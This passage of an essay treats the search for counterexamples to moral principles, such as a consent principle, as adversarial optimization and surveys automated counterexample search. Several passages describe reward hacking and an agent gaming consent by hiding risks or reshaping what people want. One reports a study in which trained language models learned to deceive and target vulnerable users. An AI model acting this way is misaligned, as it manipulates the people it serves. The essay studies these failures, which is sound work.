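# Searching for counterexamples to moral principles as adversarial optimization

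## Principles, counterexamples and optimizers

A moral principle is a general statement of which acts or outcomes are right, wrong, better or worse, or of what counts for or against them. Philosophers test principles by looking for counterexamples, which are cases where the principle gives the wrong answer. Computer programs can now do some of this searching. The search also resembles a problem in AI safety, where researchers ask what happens when a powerful system optimizes hard for a stated principle or within the limits it sets. Both the search and the system tend to find cases where the principle departs from what its author meant.

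A short, ancient example comes from Book I of Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus, a rich old merchant, tells Socrates that money is chiefly good for letting a sensible man die without having cheated anyone or owing anything to gods or men. Socrates draws from this a definition of justice as telling the truth and giving back what one has received. He then describes a man who takes weapons from a friend who is in his right mind. The friend later goes mad and demands them back. Socrates presumes everyone would admit that the man ought not to return them, and Cephalus agrees, so the definition fails within a few lines.

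McAleer spells out the argument in *Fathers and Sons*, a commentary on the passage. If the definition is true, returning the weapons is just. Returning them is not just. Therefore the definition is false. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the definition has to attack a premise, and McAleer lists three replies Cephalus could have tried. He could have insisted that returning the weapons is just, which philosophers call biting the bullet. He could have denied that the definition has this consequence. Or he could have denied that a definition of justice must hold without exception; Aristotle thought that moral truths hold only for the most part. McAleer finds the first reply hard to accept, because most people are surer of their particular moral judgments than of general principles. He also points out that Cephalus never offered a definition, and that Socrates worded the one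 he refuted.

Cephalus makes none of these replies and goes off to his sacrifices. His son Polemarchus stays and tries to repair the position. Following the poet Simonides, he says that justice is giving each person what he is due. Socrates brings back the mad friend, who is in a sense due his weapons, and Polemarchus explains that friends owe each other some good. His view is now that justice benefits friends and harms enemies. Socrates answers that people misjudge who is good, so on this view it would be just for them to help the bad and injure the good. Polemarchus accepts an added condition that the friend must really be good and the enemy really bad. Socrates then asks whether a good man harms anybody at all, and Polemarchus eventually concedes that he does not.

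Socrates is the finder, the person or program that searches for counterexamples and reports them. Cephalus and then Polemarchus act as the judge, who decides whether a reported case counts against the definition. The case space is the set of situations that the principle is claimed to cover, and the finder searches within it. Socrates made it as wide as possible when he asked whether the definition holds "without qualification". If he had asked only about ordinary debts between sane people, the case of the mad friend would not have counted against the definition.

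### The consent principle

A modern principle is more convenient to test than Cephalus' definition. The example used from here on is the consent principle, which is invented and deliberately short: an act is permissible if everyone it affects has consented to it.

The consent principle has considerable support. Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives two cases that fit it well. A guest does no wrong in taking home an ornament they admired if the owner offers it as a gift, and a surgeon does no wrong in performing a risky operation on a patient who has asked for it and signed the form. Consent is also highly valued in medical ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on human beings, which makes the voluntary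 consent of the subject "absolutely essential". However, the Code makes consent necessary, whereas the consent principle makes it sufficient for an act to be permissible. A counterexample to the principle must therefore be an act that is wrong even though everyone affected has consented to it.

Deceit provides a counterexample. Suppose a researcher tells volunteers that a clinical study is nearly free of risk, knowing that it is dangerous, and every volunteer signs. The researcher wrongs them even though they all consented. Dougherty, in *Deception and Consent*, gives this as a standard case of consent that fails, along with the case of someone who impersonates a police officer to get into a home.

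A defender will reply that the volunteers did not really consent. Dougherty calls consent valid when it waives a right and so releases another person from a duty. If the principle means valid consent, it does not cover the study. The reply is fair, but anyone applying the principle must then know which deceptions invalidate consent, and philosophers disagree about that. Some accounts start from the duties of the person asking for consent, others from what the person giving it has to be aware of. These accounts differ on cases where someone agrees under a false belief for which nobody else is to blame. Some deception also seems to leave consent valid. For example, a car owner may mislead a customer about the lowest price she would accept without invalidating the lease. To keep the target definite, "consented" here means only that the person said yes, signed or clicked. A machine can check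 this, which also makes the principle tempting to build into one.

### The parallel between finder and optimizer

Some notation makes the resemblance exact. Let x be a case, P(x) the principle's verdict on x, M(x) the correct moral verdict, and J(x) the judge's verdict.

- x is a counterexample when P(x) differs from M(x).
- x is an apparent counterexample when P(x) differs from J(x), whether or not the judge is right.

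The test needs a judge because nobody can look up M(x). In the deceitful study, P(x) is "permissible" and J(x) is "wrong" for nearly any judge. Hardly anyone will doubt that M(x) is also "wrong".

A finder searches the case space for an x where P and J differ. The finder can be a program. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), for example, describes a procedure in which a language model takes a rule for robots, writes a counterfactual situation with a yes-or-no question, and uses the question to amend the rule to make it more general.

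An optimizer is a system that chooses actions because they score highly on some measure. If the measure is P, the optimizer looks for the x with the highest P(x) among those it can bring about, without considering M. This does no harm if P and M agree at that x, but if they differ, the optimizer has found a counterexample even though it wasn't searching for one.

A system can maximize P only if P yields a score, and the obvious score for the consent principle is the share of affected people who have consented. The principle covers only acts to which everyone affected has consented, so it does not cover dragging an unconscious man out of a fire, but the score gives that rescue a zero. A designer can avoid this by using the principle as a constraint, so that the system maximizes something else, such as profit, among the acts that P permits. The danger then comes from acts that P wrongly permits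 and that are also profitable.

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what people want and that a system optimizes instead. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary management that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

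Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Consent plausibly works the same way. When nobody gains much by getting people to agree, they mostly agree to what suits them, and their agreement is decent evidence that an act does them no wrong. That evidence depends on nobody working to obtain their agreement.

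In machine learning, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy reward, which in the present notation is M(x) − P(x), with both read as scores. Early in training, the two are usually correlated. Strong optimization then pushes the system toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. Philosophers' counterexamples also tend to be unusual cases, for the related reason that the people who framed the principle had ordinary cases in mind.

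Goodhart's law is a tendency, and the damage done by optimizing a proxy depends on the proxy and on how strongly it is optimized. In the settings covered by *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing a proxy stays useful when extreme values of the true goal are more likely than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become more likely, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that when a very capable agent maximizes a proxy, the result is catastrophe unless the proxy's specification contains an astronomical amount of information. The same paper also proves that a suitable proxy can still improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained.

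With the consent principle, the finder and the optimizer both eventually arrive at manufactured consent. Pettigrew describes a case in which the owner of the ornament offers it because she always wants others to have what they want, and she is like this because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. The preference is truly hers, and she endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew thinks it would still be wrong to take the ornament, although less wrong than taking it without any offer. Here P(x) is "permissible" and J(x) is "wrong", so the case is a counterexample to the principle.

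An agent rewarded for the share of people who agree to its proposals can raise its score by proposing better things or explaining them more clearly. It can also do so by hiding the risks, asking people when they are tired or, given enough time and influence, making them want whatever it is about to propose. If changing what people want is the most reliable method, an optimizer that can do it will. A population trained to say yes would illustrate what Yudkowsky (2016) called *Edge instantiation*, in which the highest-scoring way to meet a stated goal tends to be an extreme case that the goal's author did not intend.

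The closest experimental evidence concerns approval, which is related to consent. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models, rewarding them for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The result shows that a system can learn to find the users from whom a proxy, here positive feedback, is easiest to extract. It does not show that an agent rewarded for consent would do the same, because the users were simulated and positive feedback does not waive anyone's rights, as consent can.

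Consent banners on websites are a milder human version of this. Bielova (2022), in *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns*, explains that European law requires valid consent to online tracking but sets only high-level requirements for it, so website owners can test many banner designs on their users. A site that keeps whichever banner draws the most acceptances is optimizing for consent, and may not end up with the banner that users understand best.

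### Three differences

The parallel has limits, and three of them matter for everything that follows.

A finder that reaches a case of manufactured consent only describes it, whereas an optimizer that reaches the same case brings it about. The optimizer may also steer, which means making such cases more common because they score well. A philosopher can sometimes dismiss a far-fetched counterexample by saying it will never happen, but that answer is weaker when a system can score well by making it happen.

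The finder is also trying to make the principle fail, while an optimizer produces failures only as a by-product of pursuing a high score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. Manheim and Garrabrant do keep a separate category, though, adversarial Goodhart, for collapses caused by an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. This difference in aim between finder and optimizer affects which cases turn up. A finder will report any case where P and J differ, including many that no optimizer would choose because something else scores higher. It may also miss the top-scoring case, because it had no particular reason to look there.

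Finally, the finder relies on J's verdicts, and J can differ from M. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, defines a counterexample by what most people find intuitive, but argues that intuition can be wrong and the theory right. He points out that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. *Don't Believe the Hype* (2015) argues that a counterexample establishes only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false, and one of those assumptions is that intuitive judgments about hypothetical cases are a good guide to the truth. The judge can therefore condemn a permissible case, so that the finder reports a false counterexample, or approve a wrong one, so that a real counterexample goes unreported. Such errors matter less for Socrates because, as McAleer observes, his method tests whether a person's beliefs are consistent with one another,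 and Cephalus' own verdict is enough for that. But an engineer who rewrites a system's goal because of a mistaken verdict may make the goal worse.

### The order of the steps

A full test begins with stating the principle and choosing which cases count. A finder then searches for counterexamples, and a judge decides which of the reported cases are real ones. Anyone who still wants to keep the principle can patch it by adding a clause that removes a known failure, or hedge it by wording it to allow for exceptions without listing them. After a patch, an optimizer may simply move to the nearest unblocked strategy, the option most like the forbidden one that the new clause does not cover. Both responses raise the question of whether any finitely stated principle could survive an unlimited search. Searches in practice are limited, so when one finds no accepted counterexample, someone has to work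 out how much that result supports the principle.

The remaining steps concern the use of the principle outside philosophical discussion. They cover how an optimizer that steers toward a counterexample differs from the counterexample itself, and whether a principle that fails only in extreme cases is safe to optimize. They also cover whether it would be wiser to give the principle to a capable interpreter, meaning a human or machine that applies it by its purpose and context as well as its words. These questions have to be answered before we can say what a search for counterexamples can establish.

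## Stating the principle and choosing which cases count

Before searching, the tester has to decide what kind of claim the principle makes and which situations it covers, because both decisions affect what counts as a counterexample. For instance, the rescue from the fire would refute a principle that made consent necessary, but not the consent principle.

### The form of the claim

Moral principles commonly take one of four forms, and a different sort of case refutes each.

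| Form | Example | What would refute it | Possible counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | An act is permissible if everyone it affects has consented to it. | An act that meets the condition and is wrong | At gunpoint, a man says yes to handing over his wallet. |
| Necessary and sufficient condition | An act is right if and only if no alternative would produce more happiness. | An act that meets the condition and is wrong, or one that fails it and is right | A sheriff hangs an innocent man because that produces the most happiness. |
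| Weight of one consideration | Having promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it. | A case where the consideration is present and counts for nothing, or counts against the act | Someone makes a promise under duress. |
| Ranking of outcomes | Of two outcomes, the one with more total happiness is better. | A pair of outcomes that the principle puts in the wrong order | One creature gets so much happiness from everything that it ends up with all there is. |

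The principle's form also determines what the finder must submit and what question the judge must answer. For a ranking, the case x is a pair of outcomes. For a claim about weight, the judge must say what the promise contributed, not whether the act was right overall.

Claims about weight are the easiest to refute by mistake. The best-known are the prima facie duties that the British philosopher W. D. Ross described in 1930. Ross thought that nobody could usefully state exceptionless principles about what one ought to do all things considered. Väyrynen (2011) explains in *Moral Particularism* that a prima facie duty stays in force even when a stronger one outweighs it, and may leave the agent with regrets or owing compensation.

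In a mild example from *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford when a lifelong friend turns up from Australia for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. If Hare ought to show his friend round, then "one must keep every promise" is false. The example doesn't refute Ross's claim, because the promise still counted but was outweighed.

It can be hard to tell a consideration that was outweighed from one that never counted. One sign is whether anyone has a complaint afterwards. The children do, but a robber who was promised money at gunpoint does not. The agent's feelings are a poorer sign. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards about what is in the trunk. He is quite sure he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty because of how he was brought up.

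Moral particularists, who deny that principles have any fundamental role in morality, also challenge claims about weight. They argue that the same consideration can count for an act in one context and against it in another. Pleasure often makes an act better, but not when it is a sadist's pleasure in his victim's pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. That the remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. If the particularists are right, replacing a claim about the verdict with a claim about weight protects a principle less than it seems to. A hedged claim, such as "other things equal, lying is wrong", is harder to refute because its wording already allows for exceptions.

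Some wordings make a principle impossible to refute by leaving it without content. Väyrynen notes that if "murder" means wrongful killing, then "murder is wrong" is trivially true and nobody need deny it. A defender of the consent principle runs this risk if he answers every apparent counterexample by saying that the consent was not valid. If "valid" comes to mean "of the kind that makes the act permissible", no case could count against the principle, and nobody could use it to find out what is permissible. Defining "consented" as having said yes, signed or clicked avoids this problem.

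### Standards and guides

A principle can be a standard, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or a guide, which people follow when they decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" may explain what success is, but it is useless for making investments in real time. "Have a diversified portfolio" is a much better guide. Utilitarians usually treat the principle of maximizing happiness as a standard. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on maxims they could will as universal law, and he seems to have meant it as both a standard and a guide.

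Suppose someone decides what to do by working out which act would produce the most happiness. She sees a child drowning, starts estimating, and the child dies. This is a counterexample to her method of deciding, but not to the utilitarian standard of right action. By that standard she acted wrongly, because jumping in at once would have produced more happiness. *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance* (Väyrynen, 2006) makes the general point that a theory may guide people badly and still give a correct account of what is right.

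Conversely, if Hare ought to tell the lie at the Berlin Wall, "every lie is wrong" is false as a standard. "Do not lie" remains a good guide, partly because people who judge each lie on its merits easily persuade themselves that a convenient one does little harm. Spino similarly argues in *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases* (2012) that the familiar story of a ticking time bomb that only torture can find in time has no force as a counterexample to policies against torture. A policy is a guide for officials, and the story at most refutes the claim that torture is wrong in every conceivable circumstance.

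A guide can therefore survive a genuine counterexample. Hare compares moral guides to the rule of always wearing a seat belt. In some collisions the belt makes things worse, for instance by trapping an unconscious driver in a burning car. Hare supposes, for illustration, that belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%. The burning car is then no reason to give up the rule, because a guide has to be judged by both the size and the frequency of its good and bad effects.

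Let b be the average benefit of the belt in the collisions where it helps and h the average harm where it hurts. Wearing the belt is better on average as long as 0.95b is greater than 0.05h, so the harm would have to be more than nineteen times the benefit before the rule failed. Rare cases can still defeat a guide if they are terrible enough, whereas one real counterexample makes a standard false, however small the harm.

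### How wide to make the case space

The widest case space contains every conceivable case. A tester can narrow it to cases that the laws of nature allow, that are likely to happen, or that some particular agent could bring about. The last two restrictions can admit different cases. For example, a population trained to say yes is unlikely at present, but a sufficiently rich and patient agent might produce one.

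Which cases count depends largely on what the principle is for. According to Väyrynen's paper on guidance, a guide need cover only the circumstances its user is likely to meet, and it may have some false implications. More is expected of a standard, which must hold for more than the cases already observed. If "it is wrong to harm others" merely summarized past harmings, it would not imply that the next one would be wrong. Philosophers usually go further and regard fundamental principles as necessary, meaning true in every possible world. Anyone who makes this claim has chosen the widest case space, so they cannot dismiss a case for being strange.

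Strange cases can also distinguish between explanations that give the same verdict in ordinary cases. Classical utilitarians and their critics agree that killing people is nearly always wrong, but disagree about why. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, points out that the utilitarian explanation relies on side effects, meaning the consequences for people other than the one who dies. These effects are usually numerous and serious, but not necessarily, so critics devise bizarre cases without them. Suppose that nobody else suffers from a killing, and that a new person with an equally happy life replaces the victim. Total happiness is unchanged, so a classical utilitarian who looks only at the total has no objection left, while a critic who thinks the killing wronged the victim still does.

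### The utility monster

The most famous far-fetched case against utilitarianism is Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019), Nozick imagines beings who gain enormously more "from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Suppose that each unit of income taken from someone lowers that person's happiness by one unit and raises the monster's by a hundred, however much the monster already has. Every transfer raises total happiness by ninety-nine units, so the total is highest when the monster has everything. Among ordinary people, extra income tends to matter less the more someone has, so maximising total happiness favours sharing.

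Which principle the monster case refutes depends on the judge's verdict. A judge who thinks the outcome favoring the monster is worse than an equal division has a counterexample to ranking outcomes by total happiness. Another judge may grant that the outcome is better but still think it wrong to sacrifice people to reach it. Her verdict counts only against the rule that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness.

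Hare's lecture does not discuss the monster, but his argument about similar cases also applies to it. He considers a sheriff who hangs an innocent man, knowing that nobody will ever discover the man's innocence. Common intuitions, Hare says, are sound "just because they yield acceptable precepts in common cases". A good upbringing instils a horror of killing the innocent, and people still feel that horror when a philosopher describes a situation in which killing would be for the best. Well-brought-up people would therefore recoil from the sheriff's act whether it was right or wrong, so their reaction is not evidence either way.

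This argument is about judges, and Hare does not use it to ban imaginary cases. His method for settling hard questions, which he calls critical thinking, requires a judgment that one could accept in every precisely similar situation, including hypothetical ones in which one is in somebody else's position. He also invented a far-fetched case that is awkward for his own view. As *Slaves and Citizens* (published online in 2009) summarizes it, a benevolent elite on the imaginary plantations of Juba manages slaves for the good of all, and free but impoverished citizens of neighbouring Camaica regularly seek to join them. Hare accepted that it would be right not to abolish slavery there, but added that, given human nature, real masters would be unlikely to treat slaves so humanely. Slavery is therefore permissible by his standard in a conceivable case, though wrong by his guide for the actual world.

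If Hare's argument works, it removes a piece of evidence against utilitarianism but supplies none in its favour. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) in the London Review of Books, explains that Hare derives utilitarianism from the logic of moral concepts, without relying on any moral intuition. A reader who accepts Hare's point about upbringing but doubts that logic alone can establish utilitarianism has no judgement about the monster to compare with what the principle implies.

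Elster (2011), in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, distinguishes two objections to using outlandish cases. The first is that moral principles are for guiding action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. Elster thinks this objection is importantly flawed. The second is that people cannot apply their moral competence to outlandish cases. He finds this plausible, but for a different reason from Hare's. He argues that our competence is not limited to this world, but that we cannot apply it to a case we have failed to imagine properly.

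On Elster's view, a case can be physically impossible and still usable. Most people can easily imagine a ring that makes its wearer invisible, but the utility monster is harder to imagine. Derek Parfit objected in 1984 that its quality of life would have to be millions of times as high as that of anyone we know, and asked whether we can imagine this. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell tries to repair the case by having the monster start in deep misery as well as gain more good years. The extra years alone would not be enough, because they may add little once a life is long enough for its main projects, whereas the badness of suffering has no plausible ceiling. The repaired monster is easier to imagine, but people may also judge the case differently, because giving up comforts to relieve immense suffering sounds less absurd than giving them up to increase the monster's pleasure.

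Philosophers often extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one. Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, argues in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* that this is hopeless, because a feature that matters in the imaginary case may matter differently in the real one, given other differences between them. Jackson reports in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) that Dancy thinks cases supply a checklist of features that might be important. Jackson finds this unsatisfactory, because going over cases can also bring people to a new moral appreciation.

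A universal principle makes a claim about every possible case, so one case in which it fails refutes it, even if the verdict on that case does not carry over to others. Dancy's worry therefore does not protect such a principle from counterexamples. The worry does matter if someone then bases a new principle on the invented case.

### The consent principle with its terms fixed

For the consent principle, the best case space is wider than the likely cases and narrower than the conceivable ones. Keeping to likely cases would leave out too much, because a capable agent may be able to produce a case that nobody has met. Admitting every conceivable case would bring in creatures about which no judge's verdict is very reliable. The principle now reads as follows.

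In any physically possible situation involving only humans, an act is permissible if everyone it affects has said yes, signed or clicked to accept it.

This unhedged standard gives a sufficient condition for an act to be permissible overall. It doesn't cover utility monsters, but it does cover a citizen of Camaica who asks to become a slave, however unlikely Juba may be. If the arrangement affects only him and a willing master, the principle permits it, which most judges would call a counterexample.

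The robbery at gunpoint and the deceived volunteers already refute the principle in this form. But one person is unlikely to think of enough cases to find out how many other ways it fails, or whether those failures have anything in common.

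## Running an automated search for counterexamples

A program can propose thousands of cases, but it needs some way of telling which of them are worth pursuing. A typical automated search works like this:

1. Propose a batch of cases from the case space.
2. Score each case by how far the principle's verdict P(x) is from the judge's verdict J(x).
3. Keep the highest-scoring cases and vary them, for instance by changing a detail or combining two cases.
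4. Score the new versions and repeat until the budget runs out, reporting every case whose score passes a set threshold.

The program must also discard any case that does not meet the principle's condition. For example, a stabbing cannot be a counterexample to the consent principle, because the victim did not agree to it.

In an invented run, a salvage firm asks a diver who lives alone and has no dependants to dive without a spare air tank. He signs a form agreeing to it, so the principle's verdict is "permissible" in every version of the case. The judge rates the wrongness of the firm's act at 3 out of 10, and the program then tries variations. If the firm pays him double, the rating falls to 2. If he owes the firm money and cannot repay it any other way, the rating rises to 6, so the program keeps this version and varies it again. If the firm lent him the money so that he could not refuse,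 the rating rises to 8, and the program reports the case. The example gives him no dependants because the principle would not apply if he had a family who had not agreed to the dive.

The search works because the ratings are graded. If the judge could only answer "permissible" or "wrong", it might have called all of the first three versions permissible, and the ratings would not have led the program to pursue the one about the debt.

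### The same loop in mathematics

Mathematicians already use automated search to find counterexamples. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a method that generates candidates by local search, trains a neural network on the best ones, and starts the next round from the network's output. This method produced a counterexample to a conjecture that had stood for 30 years. Another system, FunSearch, keeps a large and varied pool of candidate programs and repeatedly prompts a language model to improve on earlier ones. It needs a well-defined evaluator, meaning a procedure that can score any candidate.

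A recent result shows the value of a reliable check. The Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, implies that a polynomial map meeting a certain condition never sends two different points to the same place. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) records that Levent Alpöge refuted it in three dimensions on July 19, 2026. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map and three different points that it sends to the same place, which anyone can confirm with a page of arithmetic.

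Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, but it was not clear to other mathematicians how he had arrived at the example. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) therefore works out how someone could have found one by hand. Mathematicians could accept Alpöge's example without knowing how the search had gone.

The third step of the loop is risky because a moral search has only J to rely on. When the program keeps the cases with the largest disagreements, it also tends to keep the judge's largest mistakes. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, encountered this problem in data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a driverless car should kill. They fitted about 15 million decisions with a simple model that assigned a value to each kind of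 person or animal, with penalties for swerving and for pedestrians crossing illegally.

The largest gap between this model and the data came from a dilemma in which over 99% of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. The model strongly predicted the opposite. A neural network trained on the same data made a similar prediction, which suggested the recorded answers were noise.

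This is statistically expected, because each recorded verdict is the true pattern plus some random error, and the largest error in a collection tends to grow as the collection gets bigger. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared their model with the neural network's predictions instead of the raw answers. The remaining disagreements led them to three effects, including an "age of responsibility", and they confirmed all three in new experiments. Their model was meant to describe how people judge, so people's verdicts could settle whether it was right in a way that they cannot for a moral principle. A finder can still have a fresh judge rescore its best cases before reporting them.

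### Random sampling

The simplest search draws cases at random, which can be enough when failures are common. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 403 subtly wrong computer programs and had a language model write generators of random test inputs without showing it the programs. Within a minute of running time per program, the generators found inputs that made 58 of them (14%) fail.

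Rare failures are harder to find by random search. If a fraction p of all cases breaks a principle and the finder draws n cases independently, the chance that it draws at least one break is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one case in 100,000 is a break, 10,000 random cases have about a 9.5% chance of including one. A directed finder that makes breaks 100 times more frequent draws them at a rate of one in 1,000, so 10,000 of its cases have about a 99.995% chance of including one. For a 95% chance of finding a break, the random finder would need about 300,000 cases and the directed finder about 3,000.

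The gain applies only to the kinds of break that the directed finder proposes more often. Suppose the consent principle fails in two ways, deceit and manufactured consent, and each occurs in one case in 100,000. A finder that makes deceit 100 times more frequent but never proposes manufactured consent will never find the second failure, however long it runs. If it spends half of its 10,000 cases on random draws, it still has a better than 99% chance of finding deceit, but only about a 5% chance of finding manufactured consent.

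### Templates

A template directs the search by fixing which features of a case will vary. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) starts from causal diagrams with three two-valued variables. Harm is either a means to a good result or a side effect of it, it is either avoidable or inevitable, and the agent either causes it or fails to prevent it. This gives eight versions of every story. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 stories, making 400 items. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, so residents can't use it for a while. In the inevitable version, the city would have closed the park anyway.

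People who read a sample of these items found harm less permissible when it was a means and when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or stood by made no clear difference. Because only one feature changes between two versions, a template can show which feature changed the judge's verdict. Such matched pairs can directly test, for instance, a principle that treats acting and failing to act very differently. However, a template cannot reveal a feature that its designer left out. A template for the consent principle with switches for deceit, threats and haste would never produce the case of the firm that lent money to its diver.

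Later generators have used more elaborate filters, but they were built for other purposes. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) crosses four sets of features, has a model write a dilemma for each combination, and keeps the dilemmas on which three model judges disagree enough. This works well for collecting hard dilemmas, but it would discard the best counterexamples, which are cases where the judges agree with one another and disagree with the principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) revises written rules to reduce the spread of model judges' verdicts. This addresses ambiguity but not wrong answers, since a clear rule can still be wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model extracts dilemmas from texts and writes the two competing duties as logical formulas, which a solver then checks. The solver can confirm that the duties cannot both be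 met, but it cannot determine which should take priority.

### Models that read the principle

A language model can also read the principle and write a case against it. Given the consent principle, it may identify that a signature is evidence of agreement but not of understanding, and directly write the case of the deceived volunteers. Random sampling and templates don't use the principle's wording this way.

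A model can read the target and still fail to find a counterexample. Sinha and colleagues removed the programs that random tests had broken, along with 21 that contained deliberate traps, and gave the remaining 324 to the best language models of early 2025. All 324 programs were wrong, so each had a breaking input to find, but the models found one for fewer than 9% of them. Yet the strongest model could have solved nearly half of the underlying problems from scratch, judging by its competition rating. Models have improved a great deal since then, as the Jacobian result suggests.

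Training a model specifically to find counterexamples can also lead it to produce false ones. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model trained only to imitate counterexamples, using only false claims, lost the ability to recognize true statements and confidently invented counterexamples to true theorems. Reinforcement learning fixed this by rewarding the model based on the results of an automatic checker, which took only tens of milliseconds per attempt. No such checker exists for moral cases, so a model that produces false counterexamples to moral principles is harder to correct.

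### The Counterexample Game

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) describes a longer test of language models as finders of philosophical counterexamples than any covered here so far. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model had to describe a realistic case that the definition would misclassify. Another copy then revised the definition to handle that case, and the two steps were repeated. The instructions for revising forbade changing the subject, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.

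The experiment had two versions. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself, and in the other, three models from different companies took turns at random. In half of the chains, the models saw everything that came before, while in the other half they saw only the current definition. Opus also judged the counterexamples in both versions, and accepted one if the definition was too broad or too narrow for the case.

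| | Opus against itself | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Chains | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds per chain | 10 | 50 |
| Cycles of counterexample and repair | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Counterexamples judged | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Accepted in the first round | 69% | 48% |
| Accepted late in the chain | 17–30% (rounds 6–10) | 9% (round 50) |
| Accepted overall | 36% | 21% |

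Some of the early successes are good philosophy. A model challenged the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" by describing a stressed professional poker player who does not enjoy playing. All the human raters and Opus accepted the case. A weaker attempt challenged a definition that required neighbors to live in close proximity. The model described a rural family whose nearest neighbor is two miles away, and the raters replied that two miles can be close in the country.

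As the mixed chains went on, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Opus's rating of their accuracy rose slightly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its rating of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Many of the long definitions had turned into lists of special cases, despite the instructions. Some conditions were repeatedly added and removed. For example, the requirement that an expert should understand principles, as well as having knowledge, appeared or disappeared about four times per chain. Seeing the earlier rounds made almost no difference to how often Opus's counterexamples succeeded.

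To check Opus's verdicts as judge, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the early and middle rounds of Opus's games against itself. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and a human rater, Opus was more lenient. Drucker and Mahowald therefore treat Opus's acceptance rates as upper bounds on human acceptance rates.

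The human raters did not agree especially well with each other either. On Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, pairs of humans scored between 0.10 and 0.38, and Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46 with individual humans. The verdicts therefore contain some information about which counterexamples are good. But only Opus rated the late rounds, so the fall from 48% to 9% and the finding that accuracy stopped improving both rest on one model's judgment.

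The experiment also doesn't show that people would do better. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same game for 50 rounds, though they note that philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods. Human players might also run out of good cases and start adding exceptions.

The search also targeted definitions of concepts rather than moral principles. Several of the concepts were morally important, including consenting, lying, cheating and forgiving, but a definition of consent only determines which cases count as consent. Someone could agree that the diver consented and still think the firm wronged him. That would be a counterexample to the consent principle but not to the definition of consent.

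### Searches aimed at rules of conduct

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* reports the closest test on moral rules. A language model amends a rule until it can find no more situations where the rule fails. For example, a robot that strictly followed Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids injuring a human being, might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law refers to minimizing harm.

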